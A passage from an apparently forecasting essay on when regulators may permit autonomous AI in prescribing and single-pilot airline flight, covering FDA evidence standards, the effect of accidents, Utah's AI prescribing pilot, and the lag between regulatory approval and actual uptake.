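A new FDA standard wouldn't move the median by itself, because the evidence would usually still be incomplete. The agency's views on evidence matter at least as much as the standard. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) highlights the question of whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Clear acceptance of that tradeoff in the draft guidance due by September 2027 would be the best early sign of a shorter evidence stage.

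The court ruling could lead legislators to either loosen or tighten restrictions on AI. Texas legislators responded to a similar ruling in 1999 by exempting software, but others might restrict a chatbot that encouraged dozens of court filings.

A serious accident would probably delay several of these events at once. If an AI system caused a patient's death and the FDA took two years longer to settle its standard, the median for FDA authorisation would move from 2032 to 2033, or to 2034 if the agency also demanded another year of evidence. The forecast for ten states should move about three years later, because legislators can react to a news story without asking how often the software causes harm. A fatal crash blamed on cockpit automation could delay one-pilot cruise by five years.

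The accident may not need to be relevant, since none of the 1947 crashes that led American regulators to require a flight engineer was caused by the lack of one. Forecasters should therefore consider how officials explain an accident as well as what caused it. If investigators find a fault that the company can fix and test within months, half of these delays would be enough.

### Common errors

**Forecasters can mistake a pilot for general permission.** In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that an AI system was prescribing in Utah with "no doctor required". Six months later, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Associated Press. The state had been more careful in its own announcement, saying that it would "safely evaluate" autonomous AI (Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*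 (2026)). The four companies that Bruce lists in Utah all depend on the same office, so their pilots are evidence about one state, not several.

A forecast can go wrong by treating approval in one place as approval everywhere. China's certificate for a small pilotless aircraft doesn't permit it to fly in France. Rules can also differ within a country. Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using nursing titles, while Utah sets rules aside for AI prescribers. A forecast about what regulators will allow should therefore say which regulators it means.

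Regulatory permission can come years before widespread use. A first authorisation may cover only one drug or one hospital system. Contracts can also keep a job in place after the law stops requiring it, as they did on the Boeing 737. The president of the main North American pilots' union has called reduced crews "the single greatest threat to aviation safety", according to View from the Wing's *The Co-Pilot Of Your Next Flight Might Be An AI*. An airline whose pilots hold that view may keep two of them at the controls for years after a regulator has approved flying with one. Forecasts of jobs or costs therefore need an uptake lag added to the dates in the table, and for airliners ten years would be a cautious minimum.
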